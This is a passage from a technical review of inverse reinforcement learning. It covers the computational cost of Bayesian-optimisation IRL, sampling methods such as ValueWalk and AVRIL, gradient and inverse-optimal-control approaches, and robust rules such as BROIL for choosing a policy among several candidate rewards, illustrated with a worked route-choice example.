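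The projections can still take a lot of computation, because each iteration compares many candidates to find the one with the highest expected improvement (EI). With 1,000 new candidates in each of the 50 iterations, the projections would take about 4 billion operations, as many as solving for the 50 policies. If every iteration uses the same 1,000 candidates, their projections don't change, so the program can calculate them once, in 80 million operations. Almost all the computation then goes into solving for policies.

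The coin gridworld is so small that solving for a policy takes little computation. If every move has one outcome, the same calculation gives about 100,000 operations per policy, fewer than refitting the GP takes after 100 evaluations. Solving for a policy at all 125,000 points of the parameter grid would take only about three times as many operations as solving for the 50 policies in Börlange. The gridworld is useful for testing whether BO-IRL works with few evaluations, but nobody would need BO-IRL to save time there.

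### Exact policies by dynamic programming

Value iteration, the simplest form of dynamic programming, starts with a guess for every Q-value and repeatedly applies the recursion for Q\* to every state and action. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 66 passes when γ = 0.9 and 690 when γ = 0.99, so problems in which distant rewards matter take longer. This guarantee does not extend to the recursion in BO-IRL's appendix, which averages over the next actions with Boltzmann probabilities instead of taking the best one.

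The computation a pass needs depends on how many states can follow each action. In Börlange only one state can, so a pass takes about 121,000 updates. If any state could follow any other, each update would sum over 20,199 possible next states, and a pass would take about 2.4 billion operations.

As printed, BO-IRL's algorithm uses policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current policy and switching each state to its best action. Calculating the values means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Policy iteration usually takes few rounds, but each round requires more computation. A general-purpose solver needs a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, about 8 trillion for Börlange. A solver that skips zero coefficients would need far fewer, because each road link connects to only a few others.

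A program can save some work by starting from the Q-values of a similar reward function that it has already solved. If the two functions never differ by more than ε, their optimal Q-values never differ by more than ε/(1 − γ). The saving is small when EI selects a candidate far in parameter space from those already solved.

The number of states is a harder problem, because each variable that describes the system multiplies it. A simulated body with three joints has six variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each joint. Dividing each variable into 50 intervals gives about 16 billion states, and the joint torques would have to be divided too. Dynamic programming is impractical at this size, so researchers use algorithms that learn a policy from simulated experience.

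### Learned policies and solver noise

BO-IRL used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for its two continuous tasks. PPO runs the current policy, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It limits how far each update can change the policy, which keeps training stable. PPO does not need to list the states, but it usually finds only a near-optimal policy. It also finds a different policy each time, because exploration and the neural network's starting weights are random.

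This randomness can put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose two reward functions would have NLLs of 100 and 105 if the solver were perfect, and each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. With one run each, the worse function gets the lower NLL 36% of the time. Averaging three runs reduces this to 27%, and averaging 20 reduces it to 6%. With three runs per reward function, as in Fetch-Reach, 90 evaluations require 270 runs of PPO, compared with 1,800 if each function were run 20 times.

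Arditi, Kunavar and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Cost Functions Using Reward Parameter Search and Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the choice of runs can matter. They wanted to infer how much people care about effort when they stand up from a squat while a force pulls them backwards. Their simulated agent, a body with three joints, was rewarded for height and penalised for torque, with a single weight setting the torque penalty. They trained 20 policies with PPO at each of seven weights from 0.1 to 16, for a total of 140. They then looked for the weight whose simulated movement best matched the movement of each person's centre of mass.

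On average, a higher penalty led to less torque and a wider path for the centre of mass, as expected. But the single best run for each weight did not follow this order. For example, the best run at a weight of 0.5 did not have a narrower path than the best run at 1.0. A search that kept only the best run could therefore have assigned a person the wrong weight, which is why Arditi and colleagues recommend using averages.

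They give two possible explanations for the disorder. PPO may have settled on different near-optimal policies. Alternatively, the reward itself may be the cause, because the bonus for standing up shrinks with time and can outweigh the savings in torque, and in that case more runs would not help.

Averaging paths also has a drawback. If the body stands up hips first in some runs and head first in others, the average path may describe neither strategy. The simulation matched the shape of more than half of the participants' movements but not of several others, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that some people used a different strategy or a mixture. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so a close match is the only evidence that an inferred weight is right.

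Balakrishnan and colleagues averaged likelihoods instead of paths, but it is unclear from their wording whether they averaged the likelihoods or their logarithms. If three runs have NLLs of 100, 110 and 120, averaging the NLLs gives 110. Averaging the likelihoods and converting the result back to an NLL gives 101.1, because the best run is e¹⁰ times as likely as the next. Averaging the likelihoods would therefore be nearly the same as keeping only the best run, which caused trouble in the squat experiment.

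Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the runs share. If PPO regularly fails to find a small target, a good reward function will score poorly in every run. The noise term in the GP does not correct this, because it represents errors that average out to zero and have the same variance for every reward function.

### Sampling reward functions without planning

Bayesian IRL usually has to solve for many more policies than BO-IRL, because it is meant to describe the whole posterior. The original algorithm, Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward, solves for the new Q-values and calculates the posterior density. It always accepts a change that raises the density and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so over time it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Large changes are usually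 rejected, so the steps have to be small, which makes successive samples nearly identical. The walk may therefore have to solve thousands of planning problems.

ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, reverses the calculation. It proposes a set of Q-values and works out which rewards would produce them:

R = (I − γP̄)Q

Here P̄ is the matrix of probabilities that each state and action leads to each next state and action, assuming that the agent acts on the proposed Q-values. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 12 and leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the action's reward must be 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. Each reward takes only a subtraction when all the Q-values are given, but finding Q from R is harder because each unknown Q-value depends on others.

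The researcher's prior is over rewards, so ValueWalk converts it into a prior over Q-values. It takes the prior density of the reward R computed from the Q-values and multiplies it by the determinant of (I − γP̄), which corrects for how much the conversion stretches or compresses the space. The determinant needs recalculating only when the best actions change. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice.

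The formula also makes the slope of the posterior density easy to calculate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the slope to propose distant samples that are still likely to be accepted. To separate the benefit of HMC from the benefit of avoiding planning, Bajgar and colleagues also tested PolicyWalk with HMC. The table gives the seconds each method took per effective sample in gridworlds of three sizes. An effective sample is as informative as one independent draw, so the measure accounts for repetitive samples.

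| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. HMC contributed a factor of 13 to that speedup, and avoiding planning contributed the remaining factor of 24. ValueWalk's time grew less than fourfold from the smallest grid to the largest, while PolicyWalk's grew almost 300-fold. In the nine-state grid, the two methods' samples did not differ significantly.

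The samples also contained more than one explanation of the expert's behaviour. The expert always headed for a terminal state in the corner, whose true reward was 10. The posterior included both positive and mildly negative rewards for that state. An agent might go there to collect the reward or to escape penalties elsewhere, and the corner's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too.

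BO-IRL could not simply adopt this shortcut. ValueWalk needs as many rewards as values, so that every set of values corresponds to a set of rewards. It therefore suits problems where each state can have its own reward. BO-IRL suits problems where a few parameters determine all the rewards, as in the coin gridworld, where a three-parameter formula gives the same reward to all cells with the same number of coins. ValueWalk would sample 36 state values there and obtain 36 separate rewards, which would almost never follow that formula.

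In continuous tasks, ValueWalk replaces the list of Q-values with a neural network and samples its weights. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Training took between 2 and 19 hours, even though the method never solved a planning problem. Drawing thousands of samples from a large space takes a long time even when each sample takes little computation.

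AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar proposed in 2021, took between one and five minutes on the same tasks. It uses a variational approximation, which adjusts the parameters of a simple, preselected family of distributions to fit the posterior. It trains a network to estimate the Q-values at the same time, so it needs no separate planner. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance, but AVRIL also came close with 15.

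AVRIL gives up accurate uncertainty estimates for speed, and those estimates matter most to a user who wants several reward functions. It uses normal distributions for the rewards and only a single estimate of the Q-values. In the nine-state grid, this made its reward distributions much too narrow. The true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe cell were extremely unlikely under them, so a user would have seen one confident answer when the data allowed several. In the landing task with few demonstrations, AVRIL typically gave the expert's actions in new trajectories a probability of about 5 in 100,000, although there were only four actions to choose from.

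### Training the policy and the reward together

Guided cost learning (GCL) and adversarial IRL (AIRL) keep one policy and improve it as the reward changes. GCL uses trajectories from the current policy to estimate the partition function, adjusts the reward to favour the demonstrations over those trajectories, and updates the policy for the new reward. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the policy's and takes its reward from the classifier. The policy then learns to collect more of this reward, which makes its steps harder to tell from the expert's.

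Both methods save computation because the reward changes gradually. The policy for one reward is a good starting point for the next, so a short update can replace a full solution. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives this approach some theoretical support. Its algorithm makes one approximate policy update per reward update, needs no model of the transitions, and has guarantees for the reward it recovers.

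Gradient methods can still require full solutions. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) adjust a reward so that its policy deviates as little as possible from the expert's. They use gradients to choose each adjustment, but they still solve the decision process for the reward they are tuning. This can reduce the number of policies they compute, but it does not reduce the computation needed for each one.

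Joint training ends with one reward, and the earlier rewards are not reliable alternatives. The algorithm changes each earlier reward before fully training a policy for it, so nobody knows how well such a policy would match the expert. Balakrishnan and colleagues also note that the quality of the result depends on the heuristics used in training.

A Bayesian search cannot easily use the shared policy, because EI may select a coin-seeking reward function right after a coin-avoiding one, and a policy trained to avoid coins would be a poor starting point for learning to seek them. It might help to keep every trained policy and start from the one whose reward function is nearest in the projected space. But PPO could then stay close to the old policy's strategy, and the NLL of a reward function would depend on the order in which the search tried the candidates.

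### Working backwards from the expert's policy

Other methods estimate the expert's policy from the demonstrations and look for rewards that would make it optimal. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, use the fact that a small change to an optimal policy cannot raise its expected return. The slope of the return with respect to the policy's parameters, called the policy gradient, should therefore be zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy gradient is a sum of one term per feature, with the same weights. The algorithm can calculate these terms once and then look for weights that bring the sum as close to zero as possible, without solving for any new policy.

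The driver who can choose between a 10-minute route without left turns and an 8-minute route with two shows what this test assumes. If she takes the route without turns with probability p, her expected reward is

−(10p + (8 + 2w)(1 − p))

and its slope with respect to p is 2w − 2. The slope is zero only when w = 1. A driver who takes the route without turns on nine trips out of ten therefore appears to find both routes equally good. The Boltzmann model with α = 1 interprets the tenth trip as a mistake and gives w ≈ 2.1. The gradient test saves computation, but it treats the expert's variation as part of an optimal policy unless the researcher models mistakes separately.

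Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea so that the researcher does not have to choose reward features. Their algorithm, CR-IRL, first fits a policy to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It then uses linear algebra, with no planning, to find every Q-function that makes the policy gradient zero. Subtracting the value of each state turns these Q-functions into rewards, and any weighted sum of these rewards also gives a zero gradient.

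CR-IRL therefore calculates a whole space of candidate rewards at once. In a 36-cell grid with one reward for each of 144 state-action pairs, a policy with ten parameters imposes at most ten conditions, so the space has at least 134 dimensions. Metelli and colleagues proved that even the most flexible policy leaves as many dimensions as there are states, 36 here. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' result that a known policy leaves one free number per state.

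However, most of this space is useless. If a reward gives a zero gradient, so does its negative, under which the expert may be following the worst possible policy. So the algorithm also checks the curvature of the return. It discards basic rewards for which the expert's policy is neither a maximum nor a minimum of the return, and reverses the sign of those for which it is a minimum. It then combines the remaining rewards, including the reversed ones, into a single reward that heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy.

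This choice is useful for training. In a simulated taxi task with 100 demonstrations, a learning algorithm improved faster with the reward from CR-IRL than with the true reward, and the same happened in two continuous tasks. A reward that penalises every wrong action immediately is easier to learn from than one given at the end of a trip. But fast learning on the original task doesn't show that the reward describes the expert's goal.

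A user could keep several rewards from the space instead of combining them, and so get a set of candidates without solving for a policy at each one. They would all depend on the cloned policy, though, and Balakrishnan and colleagues object that cloning can overfit when demonstrations do not cover all the situations that matter. CR-IRL also defines rewards only for the states and actions in the demonstrations. Metelli and colleagues suggest giving everything else a large penalty, which would discourage a robot from taking a good route that the expert never used.

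### Inverse optimal control

Researchers who study human movement face the same computational burden in inverse optimal control, where they look for the cost function that explains a recorded movement by finding the weights on terms such as effort and smoothness. The classical approach is bilevel. An outer loop chooses the weights, and an inner loop solves for the best movement under them. The outer loop then compares that movement with the recording and tries new weights.

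Many bilevel searches use no derivatives, so with seven weights they may have to solve for several movements to find out which way to adjust the weights. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, get this information from a single solution. At the best movement, the slope of the cost is zero, after allowing for constraints such as joint limits. If the weights change slightly, the movement must shift to keep the slope at zero, and a system of linear equations gives the size of the shift.

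For example, suppose a person moves a hand to the position s that minimises ws² + (1 − w)(s − 1)², a compromise between staying at 0 and reaching 1. Setting the slope to zero gives s = 1 − w, so raising w by 0.1 moves the hand back by 0.1. In general, the shift per unit of w is minus the effect of w on the slope, divided by the curvature of the objective. Both quantities are 2 here, so the shift is −1. The method is called Riemannian because it treats the possible optimal movements as points on a curved surface and searches along that surface.

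Dahmani and colleagues compared the two approaches on five recorded pointing movements by one person, using a two-joint arm model. The new method took 26.7 seconds on average, and the classical search took almost four times as long, at 100.2 seconds. The typical error in the joint angles was about the same, at 4.2 and 4.4 degrees. Both methods did worse on one movement, with errors of 8.7 and 19.9 degrees. The exact difference in speed is uncertain because the test used only five movements from one person.

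The method makes better use of each solution, but it still solves for a movement every time it tries new weights. It also requires cost functions with smooth slopes. In Fetch-Reach, the reward jumps when the gripper crosses the threshold, so there is no slope to follow. A gradient search can also stop at a local minimum. For one of the five movements, the two methods found quite different weights, which Dahmani and colleagues interpret as a sign of several local minima. Starting from many points might find several explanations, but it would use up some of the saving.

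Other methods skip the inner loop by choosing the weights under which the recorded movement comes closest to satisfying the conditions for optimality. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) warn that these methods are very sensitive to measurement noise and errors in the model of the body.

Their own method compares the recording with a growing set of simulated movements. It adjusts the weights so that the recording has a high probability relative to the set. It then solves for a new movement under those weights and adds it to the set if it is closer to the recording. The probability has the same form as the ρ-projection, with costs instead of rewards. But the comparison movements are the best ones under earlier weights, so they resemble the recording much more than random behaviour would. A similar set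 might improve BO-IRL's kernel in tasks where random trajectories are poor comparisons. The set would have to stay fixed while the GP uses it, or the program would have to recalculate all the correlations after every addition.

Mehrdad and colleagues say their method converges orders of magnitude faster than bilevel search, but they report no timings. They also report about 27% less error than with weights from earlier bilevel search, although the errors they list for the five starting postures give a reduction of about 20%. Their cost weights change during the movement while the earlier ones were constant, so the improvement does not show which search method is better.

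### Why more parameters make Bayesian optimisation weaker

BO-IRL learned at most three parameters in its experiments. A grid with five values per parameter takes 125 evaluations for three parameters and almost 10 million for ten. A Gaussian process can do better than a grid only if the evaluated points provide information about the points between them.

With an RBF kernel, each evaluation quickly becomes less informative about the rest of the space as parameters are added. Suppose every parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.3. At the typical distance between two random points, the correlation is 0.06 with three parameters and 0.0001 with ten. With ten parameters, 100 evaluations leave the GP's prediction almost unchanged across most of the space. EI is then nearly the same everywhere, and the search is little better than random guessing.

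Current methods for high-dimensional BO make stronger assumptions about the function. One method increases the length scale in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. With ten parameters, a length scale of 0.55 restores the correlation to 0.06, but the search then assumes that the NLL changes more gradually along each parameter. Other methods assume that only a few parameters matter, or that the function is a sum of parts that each depend on a few parameters. A local search, such as the one in ROBOT's 60-parameter rover task, models only the area around its best points. It can handle more parameters but may miss good reward functions elsewhere unless it starts from many places.

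These assumptions fit a neural network reward poorly. It can have thousands of weights, and the effect of one weight usually depends on many others, so the NLL does not split into small parts. The ρ-projection avoids some of the difficulty because it describes every reward function with K numbers, however many weights the function has. A program could also improve EI by gradient ascent on the weights, since the returns of the stored trajectories change smoothly with the weights and can be computed without a policy.

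But the projection misses differences outside those trajectories. A flexible network could therefore get a promising ρ while giving a high reward to some unvisited state, and the mistake would show up only after solving for the policy. A later candidate could then have a similar mistake at another unvisited state, because 100 evaluations cannot rule them all out.

BO also gets less information from each policy than a gradient method does. Each evaluation gives BO-IRL one number, the NLL. Maximum-entropy IRL can use one policy to calculate the slope of the fit with respect to every weight, so a reward with 1,000 weights gives 1,000 slopes. A GP can use slopes too, but each one adds a row to its covariance matrix. For a reward with three parameters, the matrix would have 400 rows after 100 evaluations, which is manageable. For one with 1,000 parameters, it would have about 100,000 rows, and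 fitting the GP directly would take around 10¹⁵ operations. Slopes could therefore help BO-IRL with small reward families, but it would need further approximations to be practical for large networks.

Multi-fidelity BO instead reduces the compute needed for each evaluation. It uses rough, fast evaluations to choose which candidates to evaluate fully, and a GP estimates how closely the two kinds agree. A rough evaluation with a correlation of 0.9 to the full result would reduce the standard deviation of an NLL from 100 to 44. If a rough evaluation takes a tenth of the compute, the search can try ten candidates with the compute needed for one full evaluation. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only to 87.

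This could work well in Börlange, because stopping value iteration early has a predictable effect. With γ = 0.99, a third of the 690 passes reduces the error in the Q-values to a tenth of its starting size. The error from a short run of PPO has no such guarantee and could favour the wrong reward functions. In Fetch-Reach, a large target is easier to find than a small one, so a short run would probably make rewards with a large threshold look better than they are. In the original experiment, those rewards fitted the demonstrations but led to worse policies.

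Balakrishnan and colleagues also mention batch searches, which evaluate several candidates at once. These shorten the wait if enough computers are available, but the total computation stays the same or grows, because the choice of each candidate in a batch can't use the results of the others.

A neural network may be more practical if it first learns a few features and BO then searches only over their weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of five learned features, the search has only five parameters. But the features would limit which explanations the search could find. If the network never learned to detect left turns, for example, no choice of weights could describe a driver who avoids them.

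## Choosing a policy when many rewards remain

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, even if a search has found fifty reward functions that explain the expert. With a single reward function, the user just solves for its best policy. When there are several, the user can first check whether they all lead to the same action, in which case it doesn't matter which one is right. Otherwise, the user can use the set to estimate how much reward a wrong choice could lose, but still needs a rule for choosing.

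Suppose a navigation program has to pick a route for the driver, whose first trip fits both w = 2 and w = 3. The new town has routes C and D from before and a third route, E. The table gives each route's total in minutes, with every left turn counting as w minutes. The average is calculated with an 80% probability that w = 2.

| Route | Cost if w = 2 | Cost if w = 3 | Average cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
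|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: 15 minutes, no turns | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| D: 10 minutes, two turns | 14 | 16 | 14.4 | 16 | 1 |
| E: 12.4 minutes, one turn | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 0.4 |

The average-cost rule weights each candidate reward function by its probability and picks D. The worst-case cost rule uses only each route's highest cost and picks C. Regret is the difference between a route's cost and the cost of the best route under the same reward function. The worst-case regret rule picks E. This route is not the best for either value of w, but it is never more than 0.4 minutes worse than the best.

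A common reason for using averages, that gains and losses even out over many trips, does not apply here because w is the same on every trip. If w = 3, route D is a minute worse for this driver every day. Gains and losses even out only across many drivers, 80% of whom have w = 2.

The rules can also depend on properties of a reward function that can't be inferred from behaviour. Adding 3 minutes to every route under w = 2 changes nobody's behaviour, but the worst-case cost rule then picks D instead of C. Such constants don't affect the other two rules, but scale does. If the costs under w = 3 were three times as large, the average rule would pick E and the regret rule would pick C. Measuring everything in minutes fixes the scale in this example, but in general the user has to put the candidates on a common scale before comparing them.

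### Trading the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise between the average and the worst cases, called BROIL. It looks for the policy that maximises

κ × E[ψ] + (1 − κ) × CVaR[ψ]

Here ψ is the policy's performance under a reward function drawn from the set, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst fraction q of its distribution, such as the worst 5%. Only the overall average counts when κ = 1, and only CVaR counts when κ = 0.

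For the driver, if q is 20% or less, the worst cases all have w = 3. BROIL then picks C if κ is below 0.5, E if κ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and D if κ is higher. The user can therefore get any of the three routes by changing κ alone, and the demonstrations provide no information about which value is right.

In a finite problem with known transition probabilities, a linear program can find the policy. Its variables are the discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's return, so the return is linear in the counts under every candidate. CVaR also fits into a linear program, because it equals

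max over c of ( c − E[max(0, c − ψ)] / q )

where the best c is the boundary of the worst share. Dividing each count by its state's total turns the solution into action probabilities. One program handles all the candidates together, without a separate policy for each. Brown, Niekum and Petrik report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

They tested BROIL on a factory machine that passes through four ages. At each age, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing had a low average cost, but the risk of a very large cost grew as the machine aged. They drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior. The policy for κ = 1 never replaced anything, while the policy for κ = 0 sometimes replaced parts at the second and third ages and always did at the fourth. Intermediate values of κ slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved the return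 in the worst 1% of cases.

Choosing at random can be a sensible hedge. If route E took 12.6 minutes, its largest regret would be 0.6 minutes, while tossing a coin between C and D would give an expected regret of 0.5 minutes whether w was 2 or 3.

In a second test, a single demonstration crossed a grid on white cells and avoided red ones. It did not cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions with Bayesian IRL and tried two versions of the performance measure ψ. When ψ was the policy's return, even the most cautious policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too. When ψ was the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function, the most cautious policy avoided all red cells. Like regret, this second measure does not change when a constant is added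 to a candidate's rewards.

Both versions of BROIL outperformed maximum-entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. But the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so it shows that the optimiser works but not whether the posterior was right.

#### Larger tasks

The linear program cannot handle continuous states or unknown dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with gradual policy updates. Each round runs the current policy and scores the resulting trajectories under every candidate reward function. The next update then gives extra weight to the candidates under which the policy performs worst. With κ = 0.5 and q = 5%, a candidate in the worst 5% counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

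In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border. A Bayesian method computed a posterior over reward functions from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. A policy trained on the posterior's mean reward function collected 1.6 pieces on average and spent 1.2 steps in the border, compared with 8.4 pieces and 0.1 steps for the robust policy. The mean function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many individual candidates penalised being in the white area, so a policy that had to do well under all of them could not earn its reward by staying there.

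A robot-arm task tested how policies behave in a region that none of the demonstrations entered. The posterior's weights for that region ranged from −1 to 1. Their mean happened to be positive, and the policy trained on the mean spent 13.5 steps per episode there. The robust policy spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target than the other policy.

These results are good evidence that the same posterior can produce much better behaviour under a different decision rule. However, for the rubbish task Javed and colleagues reported only the best κ, which a user would not know in advance. Extreme caution (κ = 0) also caused problems in training a navigation policy, which did worse on both the average and the worst cases than the policy trained with κ = 0.2.

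### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the best policy for the average reward function also has the lowest average regret, so a user who only wants to minimise average regret does not need a special optimiser. A policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable returns minus the policy's average return. The first term is the same for every policy, and because returns are linear in the rewards, the second equals the policy's return under the average reward. For the driver, the average w is 2.2 and D is the best route for any w below 2.4, so D has the lowest average regret.

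The whole feasible set has no average, because its rewards can be arbitrarily large. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 would fix this but would favour some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the value of each state and how far each action's Q-value falls below it. They prove that this gives every policy the same volume of reward functions if the limits are wide enough.

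The average then has a simple formula. For an entropy-regularised expert, every feasible reward is λ log π(a|s) plus a shaping term that depends on the state values V. The limits are symmetric around zero, so the set contains −V whenever it contains V, and the shaping terms cancel in the average. After rescaling, this leaves

R(s,a) = log π(a|s)

For a Boltzmann expert, the average is log(π(a|s)/maxₐ′ π(a′|s)). For an expert who always acts optimally, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every visited state. Both averages reward an agent for repeating the expert's actions.

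If the model of the expert is correct, planning with this average in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal for the expert's true reward. In a new environment, the policy may not be optimal, and the prior may no longer treat all policies equally. The new environment must also have the same states and actions, so a reward attached to particular junctions in the driver's first town cannot rank routes in another town. Averaging w instead gives a reward that can rank them, because travel times and left turns describe routes in any town.

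The amount of data needed depends heavily on the type of expert. For an optimal expert who visits ten states, each with a probability of at least 10% per trajectory, 53 trajectories are enough to find the average exactly with 95% confidence. For an entropy-regularised expert in a ten-state problem with five actions, the user has to estimate the logarithm of each action's probability. If the rarest action has a probability of 10%, the published guarantee for an error of 0.1 requires about 11 million trajectories. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer might be enough.

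The experiments used small grids, and the new environment reversed the direction of every move. The resulting policies resembled those that copied how often the expert took each action in each state, except that they treated all visited states as equally important. These simulations illustrate what the average does but do not measure how well it recovers an expert's goal.

### A list without probabilities

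BROIL needs a probability for every candidate. The user can give each of N samples from Bayesian IRL a probability of 1/N. Equal probabilities don't work for a list from BO-IRL, because expected improvement (EI) doesn't pick candidates in proportion to their probability. An average over the list would therefore depend on which candidates the search evaluated.

Suppose the driver always acts optimally, the prior on w is uniform from 1 to 4, and a search has evaluated w = 2, 2.9, 3 and 3.1, all of which explain the first trip. The posterior is also uniform from 1 to 4, so its average is 2.5, for which E is the best route. Weighting the four evaluated values equally gives a higher average, 2.75, because three of them are nearly the same reward function. C is the best route for any w above 2.6, so equal weighting selects C instead of E.

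One remedy is to weight each candidate by the share of the prior that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The weights are then 48%, 17%, 3% and 32%, and the weighted average, 2.53, gives the right route. If some candidates fit the demonstrations better than others, the user also multiplies each weight by exp(−NLL) and rescales the weights to add up to one. This is practical with a few parameters, but with ten, each candidate would have to represent a huge and varied region.

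Another option is to give each candidate an importance weight, which is its prior times exp(−NLL), divided by the probability density with which the search would pick it. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which concerns reasoning in language models, uses a related method for a finite set of possible decision processes. It starts from a uniform distribution over the set and weights each process by the plausibility the language model assigns it and by how well it predicts the rewards observed so far.

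Bayesian optimisation has no such density, because EI determines each point from the earlier results. A user could get one by drawing fresh candidates at random from the approximate posterior that the Gaussian process (GP) provides. The weights would correct the GP's errors except in regions that the approximate posterior had wrongly ruled out. But each candidate requires another policy optimisation. The exponential also magnifies errors in the NLL, so in tasks where the policy solver adds several units of noise, the weights would mostly reflect that noise.

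With either remedy, we still have to choose the prior, and the best route still depends on its range. If the prior were uniform from 1 to 10, the average w would be 5.5 and C would be the best route.

Worst-case rules don't require probabilities, but they depend on the most extreme candidates. If the search also found w = 10, route E's largest regret would rise from 0.4 to 7.4 minutes, and the regret rule would choose C instead of E. Whichever rule they use, the user therefore needs to know how thoroughly the search covered the acceptable region.

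### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

As the set of candidate rewards shrinks, the choice of rule for picking a policy matters less. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set even if none of them acts optimally. Kim and colleagues assume a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They prove that adding a demonstrator who behaves differently from the earlier ones always rules out some candidates if the limit is small enough.

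To see why, suppose a reward function gives 1/n for each of the n state-action pairs in the existing demonstrations and nothing elsewhere. The existing demonstrators are optimal under it because they never leave those pairs. A new demonstrator who spends a share s of the time elsewhere falls short of optimal by s/n per step. This reward function is therefore ruled out only if the allowance is less than s/n, which is 0.003 when n = 100 and s = 30%.

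The remaining set of reward functions can also be close to the set an optimal demonstrator would have produced. This happens if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their allowances are small. It can also happen if no mixture is almost optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward function conflicts with at least one demonstrator's behaviour.

Kim and colleagues tested the second case on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, with 0 being a perfect result. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fits the demonstrators' combined behaviour, including their shared mistakes.

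They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The trained model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

In both experiments, the method selected the single reward in the set that best separated the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. The results show that imperfect demonstrators can provide useful constraints, but the experiments did not test a rule for choosing a policy based on all the remaining rewards. When the allowances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

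### Getting more information

A user can also ask the expert about situations where the candidates disagree. *Active learning for reward estimation in inverse reinforcement learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) is an early example, and the one Balakrishnan and colleagues cite. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such methods as requesting demonstrations in specific states, mainly where the expert's policy is still uncertain.

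Some questions are more informative than others. Suppose w = 2 and w = 3 are equally likely and the driver follows the Boltzmann model with α = 1. Observing another trip in the first town would add little information, because she would probably avoid the turns under either value. A choice between C and D in the new town is about five times as informative on average, because she would choose C 27% of the time if w = 2 and 73% if w = 3.

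Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy in one environment leaves the whole feasible set of rewards, so questions within that environment cannot narrow it further. Amin and Singh (2016) therefore let the learner choose new environments and observe the expert in each, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner can choose freely, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

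The driver example shows where the logarithm comes from. If w is between 1 and 10 and she always acts optimally, her choice between a 21-minute route without turns and a 10-minute route with two turns reveals whether w is above or below 5.5. Each well-chosen town halves the remaining range, so seven trips locate w to within 0.1. Amin and Singh also give a method for learners with fewer environments to choose from. It picks the environment that should remove the largest volume of candidates. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that used a single environment.

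A real expert may not be able to act in an arbitrary environment, and each demonstration takes a person's time. But the user rarely has to identify the reward exactly. To choose between C, D and E, the user only needs to know whether w is below 2.4, above 2.6 or in between. The user can stop asking for demonstrations as soon as the same route is best under all the remaining candidate rewards.

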